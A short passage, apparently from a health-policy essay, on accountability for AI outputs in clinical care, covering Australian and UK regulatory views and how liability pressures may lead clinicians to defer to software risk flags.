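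Elsewhere the rules are less clear. Maidment and colleagues found that Australian frameworks give limited guidance on accountability for AI output, and they want legal duties on developers and providers. In the UK, the Professional Standards Authority asked for clear expectations of professionals who use AI in its *Response to the call for evidence by the National Commission* (2026). The National Commission has since recommended contracts between makers and health services. These could help a clinic recover its costs, but they would not define how much checking by a clinician is enough.

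Without that answer, clinicians may find it safest to follow the software. If a psychologist overrides a flag and the patient later attempts suicide, the record will show that she rejected a warning. If she follows a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary assessment, but she is unlikely to face a complaint. A service that wants clinicians to use their own judgement has to assess an override by what the clinician knew and wrote down at the time, even if the software was right.
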